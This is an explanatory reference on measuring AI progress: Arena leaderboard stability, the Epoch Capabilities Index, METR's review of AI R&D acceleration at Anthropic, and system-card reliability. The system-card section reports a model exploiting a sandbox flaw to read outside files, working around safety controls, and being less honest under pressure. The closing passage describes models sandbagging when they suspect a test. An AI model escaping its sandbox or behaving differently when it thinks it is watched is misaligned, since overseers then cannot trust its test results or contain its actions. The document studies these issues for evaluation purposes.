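The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes rather than random ones, and recalculated the ranking. Surprising results have the most influence. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning a vote against some opponent, a loss lowers its rating about nine times as much as a win raises it. Deleting a couple of unexpected losses can therefore be enough to reverse a very close ranking.

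Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended this to adding and reversing votes. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, they changed the top model by removing five votes or reversing three. On MT-Bench, a much smaller benchmark with expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to do the same.

These results apply more to near-ties than to the ranking as a whole. Two models that are 5 points apart should split their votes 50.7% to 49.3%, a gap too small to treat as a meaningful lead. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which one model had to overtake another by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. Passing it took 13 times as many changes on average. When they changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely moved.

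Deliberate manipulation is a different problem because an attacker would not choose votes at random. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred injected votes changed the top rankings. The site uses bot detection and limits votes from each internet address to make this harder. Even so, first place on Arena is weak evidence that a model is better than the one in second place, though a handful of odd votes is unlikely to explain a 100-point lead.

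### Voters who become harder to please

Arena ratings are harder for forecasters to use as a measure of progress over several years because the voters may change as well as the models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the voters, the prompts or the site.

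For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, because it also appeared on easy English prompts and in each of the seven most common languages.

Chen and colleagues also tracked individual voters by internet address. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had started in 2023. The tracking is imperfect because several people can share an address, but people probably got used to better models and raised their standards, which would explain both results.

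Chen and colleagues calculate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site rose slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, so that share alone would not show any improvement.

Choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, even as more voters rejected both answers. This supports Arena's ratings, which come from comparisons, but suggests that user satisfaction and complaints are less reliable measures of progress. The study ends in August 2024, so it can't show whether comparisons have stayed as stable since then.

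Even if the voters stayed the same, ratings would not be comparable across years, because the prompts change too. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. Models that stay on the site get votes on the new mix of prompts, but a retired model's rating still depends on the old mix.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, and the second becomes more common halfway through. If D is retired at that point, all four models finish in different places than if D stays. Oyarhoseini and colleagues likewise found that removing an influential model could reorder much of the ranking.

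A rating gap between a 2023 model and a 2026 one is less reliable than the same gap between two current models. Voters may never have compared the older and newer models directly, so the gap depends on a long chain of comparisons with other models, made on prompts that changed over time. Regular new votes on a few old models would make such gaps more reliable.

### The current rules

The site has since changed some of its practices. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out rules, as of October 2026, that deal directly with what happened with Maverick. A model can get a public rating before its release only if the developer publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical to the one tested. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The developer must also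 keep the model available for at least 30 days.

Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. The rating calculation weights votes differently to keep the choice of pairs from biasing the ratings. Its code is public, as it was under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025. But Arena publishes only part of its voting data, so outsiders can check the method more thoroughly than the votes.

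Developers may still test several variants in private. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each unless the developer withdraws it first, and shares the results and conversation data with the developer. If the developer later releases a variant, Arena labels its score preliminary until it has enough new votes. In 2025 Arena had planned to use this label only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every model that a developer tested anonymously, but sets no specific number of votes for removing the label.

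The label is useful because a new rating can depend heavily on luck. After 1,000 votes the random error is about 11 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would start about 25 points too high. New votes will remove that advantage, but not the larger one from choosing among variants that really differ. The critics had asked the site to limit the number of variants and publish every variant's score. The current rules require neither and don't require developers to disclose how many variants they tested, so a forecaster usually can't work out how much of a new model's rating came from selection.

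## The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's unreleased models

Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models. The main evidence it could publish is a trend on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines scores from multiple benchmarks.

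Measuring a trend over several years requires a scale of this kind, because Arena's ratings drift as the prompts change and most fixed benchmarks can separate the best models only for a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 was much better than its predecessor, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The far more recent models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older and much easier benchmark, so it couldn't show the progress between them either.

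### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give every model a capability, c, and every benchmark a difficulty, d, and a slope, a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, while much weaker models score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%. Scores climb gradually (a low slope) if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and steeply (a high slope) if the tasks are about equally hard. Arena's formula is almost the same, but with an opposing model in place of the benchmark.

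Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing.

The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. The expected scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty is raised by the same number, or if they are all doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore fix WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Gringras and Salahshoor note. These two models are 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' results, so one of those units equals about 24 points on the index.

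A small invented example shows how the method compares models that never took the same test. Suppose there are three models, released a year apart, and two benchmarks:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

Rearranging the formula gives a(c − d) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The right-hand side is about 1 for a score of 73%, 2 for 88% and −1 for 27%. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, the old model has a capability of 1 and the middle model a capability of 2. If we assume for now that the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1, the middle model's score of 27% means the benchmark has a difficulty of 3, and the new model's score of 73% means the new model has a capability of 4. The new model is therefore 3 units ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common.

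However, the four scores don't determine the hard benchmark's slope, and the apparent rate of progress depends on it. With a slope of 1, capability rose by 1 unit in the first year and 2 in the second, so the rate of progress doubled. With a slope of 2, the difficulty works out to 2.5 and the new model's capability to 3, so capability rose by 1 unit each year and progress didn't accelerate.

Testing the old model on the hard benchmark would help settle whether the slope is 1 or 2. The model should score about 12% if the slope is 1 and about 5% if it is 2. In the real index, benchmarks have many more models in common than in this example, which usually makes the slope estimates much more precise. The estimates are weakest for the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think their estimates probably overstate how hard those benchmarks are.

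A single capability number also predicts other results fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

### The change to a Bayesian model

Ho and colleagues drew a model's error bars by changing its estimated capability until the fit's total error rose by 5%. The bars roughly show which estimates are shaky, but 5% was an arbitrary choice and the bars can't be read as probabilities.

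On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a report on changing the index to a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says the reasons for the change are better-justified estimates of uncertainty and the ability to compare models directly.

A Bayesian model applies the odds calculation at the start of this reference to many unknowns at once. It starts with a range of plausible capabilities, difficulties and slopes, then gives more weight to the combinations that fit the scores well. It keeps many weighted combinations instead of choosing one best answer. To find the probability that one AI model is better than another, the analyst adds up the weights of the combinations in which the first is more capable.

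This can give a different answer from comparing two separate error bars. Suppose a second new model scores 62% on the hard benchmark in the example, against the first one's 73%. If the slope could be anything from 1 to 2, the first model's capability lies between 3 and 4 and the second's between 2.75 and 3.5. The first model is ahead at every possible slope even though these ranges overlap, because a wrong slope moves both estimates in the same direction.

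Its lead could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5 units. An index can therefore rank models quite reliably but measure how fast they are improving much less reliably, and a claim of acceleration depends on the distances between models' scores.

### The acceleration of April 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress by fitting two straight lines to the best models' capabilities, using software to find where the lines should meet. They met in April 2024. Before then the best capability rose by 0.352 units a year, and afterwards by 0.689, or 1.95 times as fast. On the published scale, the rate rose from roughly 8 points a year to 16. Epoch AI later reported a similar 90% acceleration on the index, and compared it with a 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths in October 2024.

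The method often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if it caught every real doubling, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who started at even odds should end up about 72% confident. The acceleration in the real data also fell just short of the 2x threshold Ho and colleagues had set for a detection.

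The early scores add further uncertainty. Epoch AI's table puts GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so progress between these models sped up from about 3 points a year to 18. But GPT-4's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7. At the low end, the earlier pace would have been about 12 points a year and the speedup only 1.5x. Epoch AI's trend is steadier than this comparison because it uses many models. However, an error in the estimated difficulty of one old benchmark affects the score of every model tested on it, so averaging across models won't remove all of the error.

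Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the claim on four measures: the index, METR's task lengths, a combined mathematics index and an index made from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

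Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. Two separate lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

The cause is also uncertain. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's table, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated turning point. Several changes happened at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

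WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training their models for such conditions. This supports the suspicion that some of the acceleration elsewhere came from training on the kinds of task benchmarks contain. The support is not strong, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and a change of pace could easily go unnoticed. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

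A year and a half after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best public score, 154. In the autumn of 2026, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee also calculated separate scores for mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, and software engineering, where it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore have put Fable 5.1 first. By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index.

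### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All of those scores are for publicly available models, and developers have better ones they have not released. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic shared data on the efficiency of its training methods, its computing power, its staff numbers and its researchers' use of AI, but in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive.

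The scores of three unreleased models were the most useful data for measuring the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, and found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the method, so METR also tried other methods. Bot Mutiny reports that these gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, though 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* adds that almost all were around 2.

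METR based its overall judgment on this trend and on evidence it could not publish. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

METR also guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. On one reading, if the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

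The case for attributing so much to AI rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's use of computing power has grown, but it was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth should produce a steady trend. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but 80,000 Hours reports that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

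The timing also fits, since the line gets steeper at about the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff reported much bigger effects. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between code and finished software.

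For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

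### What the released models showed

Anthropic had already estimated its own acceleration in its system cards. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a figure of 1.5x or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models.

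| Estimate of the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7x |
| METR, AECI with the newer unreleased models | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR, overall judgment | about 2x (1.3x to 3x) |

The difference between 1.7x and 1.9x is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend. The later internal models' scores continue along the steeper line, which makes it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

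Outsiders could not have seen the same thing until Anthropic released those models, and companies may keep some models for internal use. Forecasters who use the public index to estimate what developers have today will therefore underestimate it by an unknown and changing amount.

Adding models from other developers reduces the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. 80,000 Hours describes the first possibility as Anthropic catching up. If that is right, the 1.9x partly reflects an unusually slow start and is a poor guide to the whole industry. If the second is right, comparing Anthropic with other developers makes its progress look smaller than it is. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the question with public data, expecting to cast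 doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

Anthropic's cautious public wording hid how close it was to a threshold it had set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just under 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Anthropic thought the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly be above 2.

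The public statement was accurate, but a reader could not tell whether the figure behind it was 1.2 or 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

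### A steeper line or a single jump

The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether the benchmark trend shows a doubling in the pace of progress. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and large runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for such a jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

A faster trend and a one-off jump would produce nearly the same scores. If Anthropic made 1.9 years' worth of progress in the past year and the underlying pace was 1.4 years' worth per year, the jump was worth about half a year at the old pace, which is quite plausible for a very large training run. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A faster trend should continue, while a one-off jump adds nothing to next year's progress unless another large run brings another jump.

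The three unreleased models are the best evidence for deciding between them, because they came after Mythos. But Anthropic finished training all three within about four months, a very short period for estimating a yearly rate. If the period were exactly four months, an error of two index points in the last model's score would change the estimated rate by six points a year. For comparison, the best public score rose by about 16 points a year after April 2024.

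Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and that the benchmark trend was only the part left public. This is a fair account of how METR reached its judgment, but it doesn't refute Ord's reading of the public evidence. Readers who have only the published scores should probably consider both 1.4x and 1.9x plausible.

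### Evidence that only METR has seen

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

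Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

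There are some good reasons to trust METR here. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the internal data changed its researchers' minds. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion.

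Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so trusting METR can't remove the uncertainty. The redactions mainly prevent outsiders from weighing those interpretations themselves or noticing one that METR missed.

### Scores near the top of the scale

The newest models' capabilities are harder to estimate because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an increase from 50% to 51% raises the estimated capability by 0.04 units, while an increase from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.7. A few lucky answers near the top can therefore look like a large advance. Faulty questions lower the estimate, because the formula counts a correct answer as a failure when it doesn't match the answer key.

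Harder benchmarks help, but few models have scores on them, so the slope problem from the earlier example returns. The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An index with more programming tests would favour Anthropic. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding new information.

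The index can still be used for comparisons despite these problems. Gringras and Salahshoor repeated part of their analysis of outdated models using Artificial Analysis's index instead of Epoch AI's. They could do this for 55% of the papers, and their two main results kept the same direction. Broad conclusions like these are much less sensitive to the choice of scale than a ratio between two growth rates.

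### Well-specified tasks and real work

AECI is based mostly on tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers can train models on similar tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do work with vague instructions and no answer key. METR gives this as one reason its estimate could be too high.

The error could also be in the opposite direction, understating progress. 80,000 Hours reports METR's observation that mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A benchmark with a fixed set of questions cannot measure abilities beyond those needed for its hardest questions.

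In a more direct test, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work in November 2026 (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's own index.

This is good evidence that a record score does not yet mean a model can replace a researcher at Epoch AI. However, it covers only one organisation's work and doesn't show how far a model fell short of the standard. It also doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because a model can improve twice as fast as before and still fall short of a fixed standard. To find out whether ability at real work has also accelerated, Epoch AI would need to give older and newer models the same tasks and grade the results the same way.

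## System cards and self-reported scores

Anthropic's estimates of its acceleration come from its system cards, and most of what outsiders know about any new model on its release day comes from such documents. The developer chooses the tests, usually runs them itself and writes up the results. Outsiders can check some of the claims fairly easily, but others depend on records or models that nobody outside the company can see.

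### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card, a document of a page or two meant to let users, regulators and other developers compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. According to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a model card has nine sections, which cover the model itself, its intended use, the groups and conditions that might affect its results, how its developers measured performance, the test data, the training data, the results, any ethical issues, and other warnings and advice.

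The proposal asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people and different conditions, because a good average can hide failures for one group. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that the proposal included sample cards for two models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic text. Each model did one narrow task, so a short card could cover it.

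Chatbot developers came to treat their models' design as secret. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* argues that system cards were meant to describe architecture and training data, but competition has made them mostly about safety tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has over 200 pages, and its section on training data and methods takes up less than one.

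### What outsiders can check in one card

Anthropic published this card on 1 September 2026. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can buy access to Fable, while Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted people and organisations.

| Part of the card | Pages | Example of a claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
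| Training | under 1 | The data includes web text, private datasets and synthetic data | No |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | The model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon | Only testers with special access |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | It has the strongest overall abilities of any model Anthropic has released | Partly, with access to Mythos |
| Safeguards and agents | 31 | It rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics | Partly, with their own prompts |
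| Alignment | 49 | It worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | No |
| Model welfare | 27 | It has a mildly positive view of its circumstances | Mostly, by repeating the interviews |
| Capabilities | 40 | It sets records on several outside benchmarks | Mostly, where the benchmark is public |

The capability scores are the easiest to check, because anyone who can afford it can run Fable 5.1 on the public benchmarks. An appendix lists the welfare interview questions and the blocklist that Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions. These details make the tests much easier to repeat.

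A comparison between companies can mislead even when every score is correct. Anthropic says its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, although it ran some of the tests itself. BusinessToday's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. If the two companies used different scaffolds or spending limits, that could explain part of the 8.5-point lead. Such differences changed scores on SWE-bench Pro by more than ten points.

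Readers have to trust Anthropic on the 0.01% figure because only the company has the records. The figure also covers only what Anthropic's monitoring caught. Anthropic does report some unflattering results, which are easier to believe. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a closed test environment) to read files outside that environment.

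Some of the most important claims are judgments about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured the effect on simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but the reader still can't tell whether the model is over the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi similarly complains that it's unclear how high a score on the November card's biology tests would have had to be to change the verdict.

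Other results come with too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. The November card includes a report that Mythos 5.2 solved "a clear majority" of an internal benchmark representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Readers would need the tasks, their number and the exact score to check this result. Launch announcements can be even vaguer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that one unnamed tester finished a 680,000-line code migration in under a day, work that would supposedly have taken a team weeks.

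OpenAI built some of the safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from private user conversations, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because the tests and grading change. A trend built by copying one number from each card is therefore unreliable. It is safer to use the scores OpenAI gives for older models in the same table as the new one.

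### Outside testers and corrections

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. For the Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and tested the model on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic didn't pay for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the outside findings as consistent with the company's own conclusion about AI research ability. This is weaker than confirmation, because METR states that it was not trying to verify claims about Anthropic's thresholds. Outside testers also don't always get the final model. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version.

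Developers also correct their cards after publication, so a forecaster who cites a score should note the version's date. Many corrections are trivial, such as the change of one score from 70.7% to 70.6% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly.

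A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 was more serious. Anthropic had trained the model on a mixture of the public training and test sets of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, but had written that it used only the public training set. The reported scores were still valid because they came from a separate set that Anthropic had not trained on. But an outsider would have had almost no chance of finding the error.

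### The two scores for o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The next-best model had scored only 2%. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own FrontierMath results two days later, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). The released model scored about 10%.

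Luck can't explain the gap. With 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch AI's, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 percentage points, and the difference was about four times that. But the two tests differed in several ways:

- *Model version.* ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. An OpenAI employee described the released version as better optimised for speed and real-world use.
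- *Compute and attempts.* OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that the score of over 25% used "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. It can pay for longer reasoning, or for many attempts from which the system picks one answer.
- *Scaffold.* Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful one.
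- *Problem set.* OpenAI used the November 2024 version of the benchmark, and Epoch AI used a larger one from February 2025.

The problem set is probably not the main reason. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all the old problems, o3 would still have scored 15.5% with those 45 answers, even if it had failed every new problem.

Compute could easily have mattered more. On ARC-AGI-1, the December version of o3 scored 76% within the compute limit and 88% without it. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize as saying every compute setting of the released o3 was smaller than the version it had tested. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the FrontierMath gap came from compute and how much from changes to the model.

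OpenAI had also commissioned FrontierMath. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this, and that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. Epoch AI explained OpenAI's access to the problems only after the o3 announcement. This is a good reason to want an independent test, but it doesn't explain the gap very well, since any advantage from seeing the problems would probably have carried over to the released model.

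The December score was useful evidence of what OpenAI could achieve at great expense, but poor evidence of what its customers would get four months later. A forecaster who plotted both scores together would see a fall in ability that never happened. FrontierMath is no longer much of a challenge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

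### How complete and accurate the cards are

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose, shows the same pattern as Anthropic's card. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose their test results but say much less about their methods, the role of outsiders or how to reproduce the results. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

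Thousands of smaller developers write cards for the models they share on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 of these cards by category. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% described uses the model was not suitable for, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model produces its outputs. An earlier review of 378 cards, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), found that developers rarely filled in ethical considerations or caveats, two of the nine sections in the original model card format.

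*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers far more models but in less depth. It uses software to turn Hugging Face repositories into bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components. The 97,940 records had an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100. Such a score depends on whether information is present, so a false statement can count as much as a true one.

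*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) comes closer to testing accuracy. Four people each checked 39 items on each of 500 model cards. The researchers also tested the models, which classify the sentiment of a text, and found that about 88% of model authors had overstated their model's performance.

Many of those authors may have been honest, since reporting the best of several versions inflates a score through luck, as it does on Arena. The result comes from small, single-task models, so it can't be used to estimate how much OpenAI or Google overstate their scores. But it suggests that errors in self-reported scores are mostly upward, so a forecaster should expect an independent score to be somewhat lower.

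*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that better cards increased downloads moderately, so their authors get only a limited reward.

### Models that suspect a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. A model that detects signs that it is being tested may avoid behavior it has learned testers dislike. In a test of dangerous abilities, it may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

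Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Then

measured rate = share of tests it doesn't suspect × rate when it doesn't suspect

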